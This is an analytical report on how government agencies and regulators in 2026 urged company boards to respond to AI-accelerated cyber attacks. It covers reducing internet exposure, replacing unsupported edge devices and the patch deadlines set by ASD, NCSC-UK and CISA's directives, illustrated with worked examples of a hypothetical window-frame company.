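The follow-up questions are more useful than the main ones. Directors should ask what assumptions underlie the current risk assessment and how frontier AI might invalidate them. In the dental chain, that question would reveal the assumption that exploits take six weeks. They should also ask whether the organisation is putting off repairs because a weakness seems minor or hard to reach. Judging each such flaw alone is risky because attackers can combine them, as the agency had warned in April.

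The agencies also told boards to look at which countries own, control or influence their AI providers and other suppliers. By then, a US export control order in June 2026 had cut off Anthropic's customers outside the United States from one of its products overnight, though the agencies did not mention it.

The second half of the guidance lists its priorities in order. The table shows them beside the corresponding parts of the June statement.

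| When | Priority for the board to oversee | Counterpart in the June statement |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Secure attack surfaces | Action 1 |
| Immediate | Reduce software vulnerabilities | Action 2 |
| Short term | Replace legacy systems | Action 3 |
| Short term | Reinforce identity and access management, and restrict unnecessary privileges | Action 4 |
| Short term | Prepare for incidents | Action 5 |
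| Medium term | Adopt AI for defence | Separate passage on AI |
| Longer term | Modernise, with security built into systems from the start | First core principle |

The sequence is the same, so the main addition is the timing, which helps a board with a limited budget because the June signatories had called all five actions urgent. Some of the timing is debatable. The signatories had said that breaches will occur, so an incident plan seems to be an immediate need, and writing one is much quicker than replacing a legacy system. The agencies may already have reconsidered this, since NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, the action sheet based on Australian advice, had left preparation to the medium term.

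The guidance doesn't define "immediate" or "short term" in weeks or months. It recommends that organisations apply patches within "defined risk-based timeframes" but leaves each organisation to set them. Most of the questions can also be answered with just "yes". For example, a manager can truthfully tell the board that the company has updated and tested its incident plan after a single undemanding rehearsal. The Australian Signals Directorate told boards to challenge management and get regular reporting and assurance, but directors need the regulators' paper from the same month for a list of what that assurance should contain. APRA and ASIC recommended using the two together.

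### How many boards take responsibility

In 31% of British businesses, a board member has explicit responsibility for cyber security, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The share rises steeply with business size. The survey covered a representative sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, so the 2026 appeals could not have influenced the results.

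| Size of business | Share with a board member responsible for cyber security |
|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 employees) | 29% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 37% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 52% |
| Large (250 or more) | 68% |

The overall figure is up from 27% a year earlier, after a long fall. Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* put it at 38% in 2021. The law firm suggested that boards may now see cyber security as a matter for all directors instead of assigning it to one. That may be true of some boards, though individual directors can easily neglect a duty they all share. DSIT noted that not every business has a formal board, which may lower the figure.

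Far more businesses say they care about cyber security than put a director in charge of it. Senior managers treat it as a high priority in 72% of businesses and in 100% of large ones. One interviewee at a small firm doubted that its leaders thought about it at all, and said "they just want to tell clients we are secure". Others said their leaders took a real interest, usually after widely reported attacks on other companies. Some smaller firms blamed the economy for tight security budgets.

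81% of large businesses and 57% of medium ones update senior managers at least quarterly, as the Code recommends. The share of medium businesses giving updates at least once a year fell from 78% to 70%. Of the businesses that give updates, 79% cover the management of cyber risk, 69% cover investment and 61% give the number of significant attacks detected. The survey did not list test results as a topic, so it can't show how many boards see evidence that their controls work.

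Only 16% of businesses had heard of the Governance Code, though it was less than a year old at the time. Among large businesses, which it was partly designed for, 51% had heard of it.

The Australian evidence is more recent but weaker. Participants in the roundtables told APRA and ASIC that boards had become more engaged with the threat, and that for many the turning point was Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. The participants were talking to their own regulators, so they had some reason to describe their boards as attentive, and the paper gives no percentages.

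### Who has to comply

The June statement is only advice, but financial firms are less free to ignore it because their regulators asked for many of the same things and can act under rules that already bind the firms.

Australia's regulators were the most forceful. In its letter of 30 April, APRA told boards to understand AI well enough to challenge management and to oversee a strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite. It also told firms to patch promptly and close vulnerabilities. APRA said it would step up supervision of firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately for their size and complexity, and take enforcement action where appropriate. ASIC called cyber resilience a core part of a licensee's obligations and asked each firm to present ASIC's letter to its board and risk committees. Like the June signatories, ASIC wrote that its expectations were not new.

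ASIC had recently shown that it would go to court. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Australian firm Clayton Utz, describes the case of FIIG Securities, whose security failures over four years led to the theft of 385 gigabytes of confidential data on about 18,000 clients. The Federal Court imposed a penalty of A$2.5 million, the first civil penalty for cyber security failures under the general obligations of a financial services licence. The lawyers concluded that directors and senior executives cannot delegate their accountability. However, the court penalised the company, so the case is weaker evidence about what directors themselves could lose.

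Canada's regulator, OSFI, was milder. It wrote that it expects institutions' governance to address emerging threats, in line with its existing guidelines, and listed measures that institutions "can consider", such as giving boards timely information on how faster attacks could affect the firm. In Britain, the *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* from the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told regulated firms to make sure that boards understand frontier AI risks and that investment decisions reflect the threat, including the danger from systems that vendors no longer support. The authorities added in a closing note that they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

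Government bodies also have fewer choices, although the press overstated how few. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026) introduces Policy Advisory 001-2026, the Home Affairs document that forecast a "vulnerability storm". GovTechReview's *Getting the basics right* (2026) reported its release on 1 June. According to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, the advisory told government entities to confirm which executives are accountable for cyber risk, and to find and fix gaps that attackers with AI could exploit. The Australian Government's *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* describes such advisories as guidance to help entities carry out the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the government's security rules, although iTnews called this one mandatory. The obligation comes from the framework,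 which requires entities to reach the second maturity level of the Essential Eight for measures such as patching applications. NCSC New Zealand also told its country's agencies to confirm executive accountability.

Several law firms summarised the June statement for clients, including Covington on its blog Inside Privacy, Alston & Bird, and Mishcon de Reya in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). Each of these three passed on the message that cyber risk is a matter for leaders or listed the practical actions, and none suggested that the statement changes directors' legal liability.

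American case law gives a reason for their restraint. *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), a guest post on The D&O Diary, sets out the law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors may be liable if they fail entirely to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Both require bad faith, not just negligence. A general warning from five governments doesn't come from a company's own reporting system, so by itself it probably counts for little under this test. Directors would be at much greater legal risk if they read and ignored an internal report that critical updates were months overdue.

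The statement could still matter indirectly, because a regulator or claimant could later cite it to argue that a board had adequate warning. APRA and ASIC have put it on a list of resources for firms preparing for frontier AI. This is a guess, and no court has to accept the argument.

### Appeals and duties

The British record gives good reason to doubt that appeals alone achieve much. Directors have had a government toolkit for years, yet the share of businesses with a board member responsible for cyber security fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2025. A paper on the Governance Code published by the UK Parliament acknowledged that many businesses of all sizes still fail to protect themselves adequately despite the guidance, partly because of a lack of understanding and ownership at the most senior levels. In the latest survey, DSIT found that 46% of businesses that had come across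 government guidance took no action, up from 39% a year earlier, and only 11% made any change to governance.

On this evidence, the June statement will mostly influence boards that were already inclined to act. Finance and insurance, where regulators can punish neglect, has the highest share of businesses with a board member responsible for cyber security, at 54%. This gives some support to those who favour legal duties, but less than the figure suggests, because financial firms have more to lose from an attack anyway and information and communication businesses come close at 51%.

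Imposing duties has had disappointing results too. Australian government entities are supposed to reach the second level of the Essential Eight. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* reports that only 22% did in 2025, even with credit for alternative safeguards. The figure was 15% in 2024 and 25% in 2023, before the tougher requirements that the agency introduced that November had an effect. In the same period 92% of entities were rated "Effective" overall under the government's security framework, and 90% had an incident response plan. An organisation can evidently meet most of its formal duties and still lack the controls that stop an attacker.

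Voluntary schemes sometimes grow quickly. The share of large British businesses with a Cyber Essentials certificate rose from 21% to 35% in a year. The survey doesn't establish why. Customers may have demanded certificates, but interviewees repeatedly linked their boards' new interest to attacks in the news. If events persuade directors more than advice does, the agencies chose a good moment, because Mythos was fresh in directors' minds. But some interviewees doubted that publicity led to more than general awareness.

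The Australian figures also show an advantage of measuring compliance with duties, since the government at least knows how far its own entities fall short. Nobody collects equivalent results on whether companies have acted on the June statement, which contains no measures for them to report against. ASIC can ask a licensed firm for the test results behind its board's confidence. No financial regulator oversees the dental chain, so its own directors or an insurer would have to ask. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warn AI is shrinking the window to act on cyber* noted that underwriters would regard unsupported systems as a known exposure that the client has done nothing to reduce.

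## Reducing exposure and replacing unsupported systems

Practical actions 1 and 3 of the June statement cover systems connected to the internet and systems that their makers no longer update. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies asked leaders to "challenge whether systems need to be exposed at all", and described unsupported systems as "easy targets". A director who wants evidence of security could start by asking for a full list of the company's systems in each category.

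Reducing exposure and replacing unsupported systems both remove targets instead of defending them. Once a company has switched off a server, nobody has to patch it, monitor it or know its flaws. Removal also protects against flaws that only an attacker has found, which patching cannot do.

### Reducing the attack surface step by step

A hypothetical company that makes window frames has three systems facing the internet. The first is a remote-access gateway, a device at the edge of the office network through which staff log in from home. The second is a test server that a contractor set up three years ago to try out an ordering website, using a copy of the customer list. The project ended and everyone forgot the server. The third is the controller of the cutting line, a small industrial computer that the company put online so the line's manufacturer could diagnose faults remotely.

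The company first has to find out that it has all three. Its equipment register will not show the test server, because the contractor never entered it, but a search from outside will. CISA's *Internet Exposure Reduction Guidance* recommends services such as Shodan and Censys, which scan the internet for connected devices and let anyone, including attackers, search the results. ASD's February 2025 guide for technical staff, *Mitigation strategies for edge devices*, warned that organisations often know little about the edge of their own network. ASD had frequently found devices there that were missing from the owner's records, and others that offered more services to the internet than the owner realised, such as a firewall with an unused remote login. An outside scan can miss things too, such as a server rented from a cloud provider under a contractor's name, so the company should also check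 its invoices.

Next, someone has to ask whether each connection is needed. CISA suggests four questions: whether the system is essential to operations, what business need requires the exposure, whether the organisation can restrict access to the system or secure it better, and whether the patches are up to date. IT staff can answer the last two, but usually not the first two. At the window company, the sales manager confirms that nobody uses the test server, and the factory manager says the manufacturer's technicians connect to the cutting line about four times a year.

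The company can then remove or restrict each connection. It checks that nothing depends on the test server, deletes the customer list and switches the server off. Technicians need the controller for only a few hours a year, so the company closes its direct internet connection and makes them log in first to a jump host, a closely monitored computer that staff turn on only when they expect a visit. The gateway has to stay reachable from the internet, but the page where administrators change its settings does not. ASD advised organisations never to expose such pages to the internet, because critical flaws turn up in them more often than in interfaces built for public use.

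Finally, the company isolates the remaining systems by putting the gateway and the controller in separate parts of the network, so that an intruder on one cannot go straight to the other.

| System | Who needs it from outside | What the company does | What is still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | Staff, every day | Keeps it, closes the settings page, patches it and requires a second proof of identity | The login page |
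| Test server | Nobody | Deletes the data and switches it off | Nothing |
| Factory controller | The manufacturer, four times a year | Replaces the direct connection with a jump host | The jump host, for a few hours a year |

None of this needs advanced technology, and it mostly takes staff time. The benefits won't last unless someone repeats the work, since another contractor may set up another test server next month. CISA recommends regular reviews.

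Disconnecting a system can also cause harm. In separate advice on exposed systems, CISA told owners to assess the safety risks and effects on operations before changing anything, and to consult the utilities and business partners that might depend on the connection. If the controller's internet link also carried fire alarm signals to an outside monitoring firm, the company would need to know that before cutting the link.

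Some organisations can reduce their own exposure by using software that a reputable cloud provider hosts and patches, an option the Australian Signals Directorate suggested considering in April 2026. This could suit the window company's ordering website, but the security of its customer data would then depend on the provider. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025, found that 48% involved a third party, up 60% on the previous year. Only 23% of the third-party organisations it examined had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts.

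### Why unsupported systems become more dangerous

The June signatories wrote that unsupported systems "are not just technical debt, they are strategic liabilities". Technical debt is upkeep that an organisation has put off and will have to do later. The signatories didn't explain what makes a liability strategic, but flaws accumulate in unsupported systems, which is a good reason to treat them differently from other overdue maintenance.

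Suppose people find four serious flaws a year in the window company's model of gateway. While the maker supports it, the company closes each flaw within two weeks, so attackers have at most eight weeks a year in which a known flaw is open. After support ends, new flaws stay open, so there are four after one year and twelve after three. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, there are twenty-four after three years, and any one of them may be enough for a break-in. Managers find it easy to leave the gateway in place because it still works perfectly well.

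Attackers study patches to find flaws. If an unsupported gateway shares code with its successor, a patch for the successor may show them how to break into the old gateway, which will never receive the fix.

Unsupported devices also endanger the newer systems behind them. CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) warned that state-backed attackers use them to get into modern, supported systems. CISA said that devices at the edge of a network attract attackers because they reach far into the network and are linked to the systems that manage logins, in a text reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation*. A company that keeps an unsupported gateway to save money may therefore be risking everything its staff can reach from home.

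Organisations can usually budget years ahead to replace systems that will lose support, because makers tend to announce when support will end. A US policy already requires federal agencies to phase out unsupported systems "as rapidly as possible" and to plan and budget for it.

### Replace, isolate or add other safeguards

An organisation can replace an unsupported system, isolate it, or add compensating controls. Only replacement restores access to patches. Compensating controls make a flaw harder to exploit without fixing it, such as a filter that blocks unusual commands or an alert when someone logs in at night.

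ASD's 2025 guide for technical staff advised organisations that can't replace a system immediately to identify the risk and make an informed decision about it, look for compensating controls, and schedule the replacement. However, ASD strongly recommended replacing devices at the edge of a network immediately. The window company's gateway, for example, has to accept connections from the internet, so the company can't isolate it without making it useless. CISA, the FBI and NCSC-UK advised owners who can't replace a device immediately to install the last software version the maker supported, but that version covers only the flaws known when the maker released it.

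Industrial equipment is harder to replace. A cutting line may last decades, but the software in its controller loses support much sooner, and a new controller may not work with the old motors and sensors. Suppose the window company's controller is already unsupported. A new one costs £60,000, and fitting it stops production for ten days at £15,000 a day, for a total of £210,000. Isolating the old one from every other network costs £20,000, plus £8,000 a year in staff time, because workers have to carry cutting orders to the machine on a memory stick and scan the stick for malicious software. Over ten years, isolation costs £100,000 in total.

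Isolating the controller costs £110,000 less than replacing it, or £11,000 less a year, but leaves more risk. If an attack on the line would cost £500,000, isolation is worthwhile only if replacement would cut the yearly chance of an attack by less than 2.2 percentage points. That is plausible if the controller is fully cut off, but much less so if the technicians insist on remote access.

Combining isolation and replacement works better than either alone. The factory closes for a long overhaul in two years, and the company could fit the new controller then without losing any extra production. Isolating the old controller until the overhaul costs £20,000 plus £16,000, and replacing it costs £60,000, for a total of £96,000. That is slightly less than ten years of isolation, and it gives the company a controller that receives patches. Real factories' figures are less tidy, and some makers have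 gone out of business, but fitting a replacement during a planned stoppage is nearly always cheaper than doing it in a hurry.

Compensating controls are often the quickest option to set up and the weakest. An alarm helps only if someone responds to it, and a filter stops only the attacks its designers anticipated, so these controls make most sense as a temporary measure. Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing, for example when a technician plugs in a mobile modem to avoid a long drive.

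New equipment also has flaws. ASD's guide describes a campaign between December 2023 and February 2024 in which attackers used zero-days in a widely used remote-access product from Ivanti. They altered the login page to record passwords, then used the stolen accounts to get into internal networks. Even customers who had installed every patch were exposed. Replacing an old gateway won't prevent the next flaw, but that flaw will probably get a fix. Before replacing the gateway, the owner should also check it for signs of an intruder, since someone who has stolen passwords from the old device can use them on the new one.

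### Earlier guidance and the American directive

The agencies had been giving more specific versions of this advice for years. CISA's *BOD 23-02* (2023) required US federal civilian agencies to deal with management interfaces, such as the gateway's settings page, that they had exposed to the internet. In February 2025 all six agencies behind the June statement took part in a series on edge devices, announced in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes publish series to sound alarm on cyber security threats*. ASD led the executive version of *Mitigation strategies for edge devices*, and agencies from Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic joined in. The first of its seven strategies are to find out where the network's edge is and to replace anything that has lost support. The agencies also wrote that edge devices "have a poor track record for product security".

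The 2025 series covers routers, firewalls and remote-access devices. ASD's advice of 9 April 2026 applies to every system with an outside connection and to attack paths, which are the routes an intruder could take from one system to the next. ASD wrote that organisations that had already reviewed their exposure should do so again because the threat had changed. It also told organisations to remove or replace unsupported software. CISA's exposure guidance has the clearest method but deals with old equipment only through the question about patches. NCSC New Zealand called reducing exposure one of the most effective ways to cut the number of exploits aimed at an organisation. It singled out administrators' login pages, legacy systems and operational technology, which includes factory controllers, as systems to take offline.

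All of these except the 2023 directive are advice. On 5 February 2026, CISA issued a much more demanding order, Binding Operational Directive 26-02, *Mitigating Risk From End-of-Support Edge Devices*. It covers firewalls, routers, switches, wireless access points and similar equipment, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. The deadlines in the table come from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*.

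| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software on edge devices to a supported version, if one exists and the update would not hinder critical functions |
| 5 May 2026 | Send CISA an inventory of devices they have that appear on its list of unsupported equipment |
| 5 February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by that date, and extend the inventory to all edge devices that have lost support or will lose it within a year |
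| 5 August 2027 | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a continuous process for finding such devices and removing them before support ends |

The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, though it also covers equipment that contractors run for them. It exempts operational technology, where replacement is hardest, and cloud services from the government's approved marketplace. CISA, the FBI and NCSC-UK urged all other organisations to follow it. CISA's list of unsupported devices would have made this easier, but CISA did not publish it, according to Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026).

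The deadlines seem slow, given that attacks may follow within days of a flaw's discovery. An agency could comply and still run an unsupported firewall for a year, or for eighteen months if the model isn't on the list. CISA wrote the directive two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and it had to allow for agencies' budgets. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expected agencies to bear most of the cost, and those with a lot of old technology to replace entire systems. But CISA had already shown that it could move faster. Its emergency directive *ED 25-03*, issued during a 2025 attack campaign, ordered agencies to account for all their Cisco firewalls of certain types, check them for intruders and disconnect those without support. An agency that had replaced its old firewalls on schedule would have had fewer to disconnect during the attacks.

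Agencies are unlikely to meet the deadlines. CISA tracks their progress with the White House budget office but doesn't fine agencies that fall behind. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that more than 75% of federal civilian agencies had missed a deadline in a separate directive on cloud security, and that CISA has no power to compel them to comply (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). Agencies probably won't do better on edge devices, because replacing hardware costs more than changing cloud settings, although firewalls are easier to count than cloud settings.

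### ASD's guidance of 6 July 2026

Two weeks after the June statement, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) gave government, critical infrastructure and large enterprises 19 actions, grouped into immediate, short-term, medium-term and long-term steps. The list mainly covers internet-facing services, where ASD warned that attackers may use AI to hit many victims at once.

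ASD told organisations to identify all their internet-facing services every day, remove those they don't need, and make progress on removing or replacing those without vendor support. Until those are gone, organisations should monitor them more closely and add compensating controls. This advice is part of an opening group of six actions, which appear to be the immediate ones and include naming an executive who is accountable for AI-related risk.

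ASD assigned three of the six to the board or executive committee. One is to provide enough staff and money, and the other two are decisions about risk. Leaders should accept more risk that internet-facing services will be briefly unavailable because of more frequent patching or a faulty patch. They should also accept less risk that attackers will break into services that lack vendor support, and treat removing those services as far more urgent. These two decisions are the most concrete version of the "long-standing trade-offs" that the June signatories had asked leaders to reassess. A manager who wants to disconnect an old ordering system can now cite official advice that a short outage is better than a break-in.

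The next actions limit the damage that the remaining services can do. ASD recommended giving each service's accounts as little access as possible, separating the services from one another and from the corporate network, and switching off unnecessary features and weak protocols. It then recommended checking that these measures work. Later actions include considering hosted cloud services, choosing better suppliers and using AI to find flaws. Near the end, ASD asked organisations to consider which of their other devices would benefit from similar measures. The only long-term action is to redesign the whole architecture.

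Reducing exposure before replacing unsupported systems makes sense for the window company. In the first days, it would deal with the test server and the gateway and take the controller off the internet. Replacing the controller can then wait for the overhaul. ASD's joint August guidance for boards lists the steps in the same order. iTnews reported that the Australian government's earlier advisory also put both steps before adopting AI.

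Daily identification is a demanding standard. A company with three exposed systems hardly needs it, but a large organisation may have thousands, and its staff can expose another in minutes. ASD did not set dates for its four stages, so an organisation could "progress" the replacement of an old system for years. CISA's slower directive is easier to enforce in this respect, or at least to audit.

### How often attackers enter through edge devices

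Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, excluding those caused by staff error or misuse. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, ahead of stolen logins at 13%, and their share was higher in manufacturing, at 38%. These figures cover all kinds of software, not just edge devices.

Firewalls, routers, switches and remote-access devices played a part in 5% of breaches, up from 1.5% a year earlier, according to Eclypsium, a security company that sells protection for such equipment. Part of the rise is due to Verizon now counting some remote-access cases under network devices rather than servers. Verizon's previous report also suggests that the 1.5% figure was too low. According to SecurityWeek, that report found that vulnerability exploitation accounted for 20% of breaches, and that edge and remote-access devices were the target in 22%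 of those cases, up from 3%. Multiplying the two percentages gives roughly 4% of all breaches. On that basis, the share grew only a little in the latest year, after a sharp rise the year before.

Five per cent is a large share given how few of these devices there are. In a two-month study of the Australian internet, ASD counted 17.9 million visible devices, of which 212,000, or 1.2%, were edge devices. The comparison is rough, because Verizon's breaches come from 145 countries. According to Eclypsium, Pat Opet, the head of information security at JPMorganChase, told a conference in 2026 that half of the critical vulnerabilities the bank had dealt with in the past year were on devices at its perimeter.

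It is less clear how much of this equipment is unsupported, because neither ASD's count nor Verizon's percentages separate old devices from current ones. CISA wrote that it knew of "widespread exploitation campaigns" against unsupported edge devices but gave no number. Its directive required agencies to start by making an inventory and sending it to CISA, which suggests that even the US government lacked a complete count of its own unsupported devices. Without comparable figures from other companies, a board can't tell whether its company has more old equipment than its peers. It can still ask for the two lists and check next quarter whether they are shorter.

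## Patching faster

The June statement asked leaders to install patches faster but did not say how fast. Three of the agencies had published more specific advice between April and June 2026, but they disagreed, mainly about minor flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate suggested installing every patch, while CISA told US agencies that they could leave many flaws unpatched until they next rebuilt the affected system.

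### How a patch gives away the flaw

Suppose a researcher finds the flaw in the dental clinic's booking software that exposes patients' pages, and reports it privately to the maker. The maker writes a patch and releases it with a notice describing the flaw and a CVE number, an identifier from a public list of known vulnerabilities.

The clinic's parent chain then has to notice the release, find out which of its computers run the affected version, test the patch on a spare copy, and wait until it can take the booking system down. If those steps take one, two, five and up to seven days, the chain may need 15 days to install the patch. Cutting the tests to one day would save four days. Installing patches every night instead of once a week would save up to six days without reducing testing.

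Attackers start from the same patch and compare the software before and after the update. Here they would find a new instruction that checks whether the person requesting a page is the patient it belongs to, and they could infer that older copies skip the check. If the maker keeps its source code secret, attackers can compare the finished program files instead, though this takes more skill. Language models suit the task because it consists of reading code and working out why somebody changed it. CISA warned in *BOD 26-04* (2026) that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" once a patch is out.

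The danger grows again when someone publishes a working exploit, because attackers no longer need the skill to write one. On 10 February 2026, a demonstration exploit appeared online for a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Scanning for vulnerable systems surged within 24 hours, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Urges Immediate BeyondTrust Update to Patch RCE Vulnerability* (2026). Within a week, CISA had confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

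### How long attackers need

Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, quotes an estimate by the security company Checkmarx that the median time from the disclosure of a vulnerability to its exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days in 2026. Checkmarx's researchers expect it to be one minute by 2028. Nobody could install a patch that quickly, so if that forecast is right, organisations would have to rely on other defences for any flaw that attackers exploit.

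A median of this kind covers only the flaws that attackers exploited, which are a minority of all flaws. If Checkmarx grouped flaws by year of disclosure, the recent figure would be too low, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 cannot yet have taken 840 days to exploit. The fall is probably real, but the way the company counted may account for part of it.

Attackers also use very old flaws. In August 2026 CISA recorded new exploitation of several flaws that makers had fixed long before, including two from 2015, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Even if an organisation installs new patches within hours, an attacker could still break in through an eleven-year-old flaw on a forgotten server.

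### Daily patching in Australia, updates by default in Britain

In its notice of 9 April, the Australian Signals Directorate asked organisations to adopt a "patch every day mentality", especially for anything exposed to the internet, and suggested scheduling outages more often to allow for it. It advised against waiting for severity ratings. It warned that attackers could combine minor flaws, and that AI may find flaws faster than anyone can rate them, so organisations that patch by rating may have no rating to go by. The agency did not set a deadline in days.

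NCSC-UK's notice of 1 May is mostly about the volume of patches to come, which Ollie Whitehouse forecast as a "patch wave". Software makers have put off security work for years, and he expected AI to cause a "forced correction" across all types of software, including open-source programs and online services, Computer Weekly reported. According to SQ Magazine, his recommendations included a policy of updating by default, automatic updates even for small built-in computers, and hot patching, which changes a program while it runs so that it doesn't need a restart.

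Updating by default means that an organisation installs every update unless it has a reason not to. NCSC-UK's 2024 guidance on managing vulnerabilities recommended doing this within five days for internet-facing services and 14 days for internal ones. The Cyber Essentials certification scheme is less demanding. It gives certified organisations 14 days to install updates for flaws that the vendor rates critical or high-risk, whether the affected system is internet-facing or internal.

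### CISA's directive of 10 June

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 twelve days before the June statement. Nick Andersen, who signed the statement for CISA, presented the directive. Like the agency's February directive on edge devices, it binds federal civilian agencies and sets exact deadlines.

It replaces two earlier directives. The first, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems, according to Automox, which sells patching software. The second, BOD 22-01 of November 2021, created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, CISA's public list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Agencies had 14 days to fix recent flaws on the list and six months to fix older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). They had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's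 *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA had also begun to set shorter deadlines for particular flaws under attack. The Record's *CISA shortens patch deadline for critical Ivanti, SolarWinds bugs* describes one case, involving help-desk software that many government offices use.

Under the new directive, agencies ask four questions about each flaw. The definitions come from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, which reproduces the directive's table. The guide is by CERT/CC, a software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

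1. Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
2. Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network?
3. Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
4. Would they gain total control of the software, or see all the information on the system, as opposed to partial control or limited information?

CISA publishes answers to all but the second question, which each agency has to answer for its own systems. According to Automox, an agency that doesn't know whether outsiders can reach a system has to assume they can. Agencies no longer have to use the usual severity score, which runs from 0 to 10 and doesn't account for where the system is.

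The four answers produce 16 combinations, which reduce to five outcomes.

| Deadline | Which flaws |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | In the KEV catalog and gives total control, if the system is exposed, the attack is automatable, or both |
| 3 days | In the catalog, exposed and automatable, with partial control; or not in the catalog, but exposed, automatable and gives total control |
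| 14 days | Every other flaw in the catalog; also flaws outside it on exposed systems that are either automatable or give total control |
| 60 days | Not in the catalog, and either exposed with no other "yes", or automatable on a system that is not exposed |
| Next major upgrade or rebuild | Not in the catalog, not exposed and not automatable |

A flaw with any three "yes" answers therefore falls under the three-day rule. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reported this correctly, as did AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, which quotes Chris Butera, the CISA official in charge of cyber security. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* illustrated the rule with a flaw that meets all four tests, which a reader could easily take for the minimum.

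Two vendors misstated the deadlines. Tenable wrote that agencies have three days to patch every flaw in the catalog that gives total control, but they have 14 days if the affected system isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated. Automox wrote that the worst flaws get a longer deadline on systems that outsiders can't reach, but the deadline is still three days because such a flaw meets the other three tests.

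For flaws that don't have to be fixed within three days, the number of "yes" answers no longer determines the deadline. A single "yes" means 14 days if the flaw is in the catalog, 60 days if it is exposed or automatable, and no fixed deadline if it gives an attacker total control. CISA evidently gives most weight to proof that attackers already use a flaw.

These are calendar days, as InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* points out, so a weekend uses up most of a three-day deadline. The clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog or when the agency finds it on one of its systems, whichever comes first. An agency may get more time if it disconnects a system from the internet, and less if CISA adds the flaw to the catalog. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculated that disconnecting a system lengthens the deadline for 76.7%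 of its flaws. The true share may be higher, because the directive's table gives a longer deadline to every uncatalogued flaw on a disconnected system. Either way, agencies have a strong reason to reduce their exposure.

The check for intruders is new. The Record quotes CISA's reason: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor." Someone who broke in on Monday still has access after the agency closes the hole on Wednesday. Inside Privacy sets out CISA's suggested timetable, counted from the moment the flaw enters the catalog:

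- Within 2 hours, staff work out which systems are affected and who should respond.
- Within 24 hours, they collect evidence, install the patch and start to contain any break-in. They copy the contents of the computer's memory first, because switching the machine off erases them.
- Between 24 and 48 hours, they search the evidence for signs of an intruder.
- By 72 hours, they write a report and decide whether to escalate.

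Agencies have to meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, so no compliance figures existed at the start of that month. Cloud providers that serve the government have more to lose than the agencies, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies them, will revoke the certification of any provider that doesn't follow its new rules after 7 March 2027. In response to the directive, FedRAMP brought those rules forward from June 2027 to 7 December 2026.

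### Two flaws under three agencies' rules

The window-frame company learns of two vulnerabilities on the same morning. One is in its remote-access gateway. A stranger without a password can take full control of the device with a single request to its login page, and a simple script can repeat the attack on thousands of gateways. The other is in a staff holiday calendar that only people on the office network can open. With some patience, a logged-in employee can read the program's settings, including the password it uses to look up names in the staff directory. Nobody has used either flaw in an attack so far.

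| Rule | Gateway flaw | Calendar flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate, April 2026 | As quickly as possible, with patching every day | Consider patching it too, whatever its rating |
| NCSC-UK, 2024 guidance | 5 days | 14 days |
| Cyber Essentials | 14 days | No deadline if the maker rates it minor |
| CISA, June 2026 | 3 days, plus a check for intruders once it is in the KEV catalog | Next major upgrade or rebuild |

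The agencies broadly agree about the gateway. Whether the company has one day or five to patch it, the usual monthly update is too slow. Their advice differs more on the calendar, which the company would patch within two weeks under NCSC-UK's guidance but perhaps not for years under CISA's directive.

### Should minor flaws wait?

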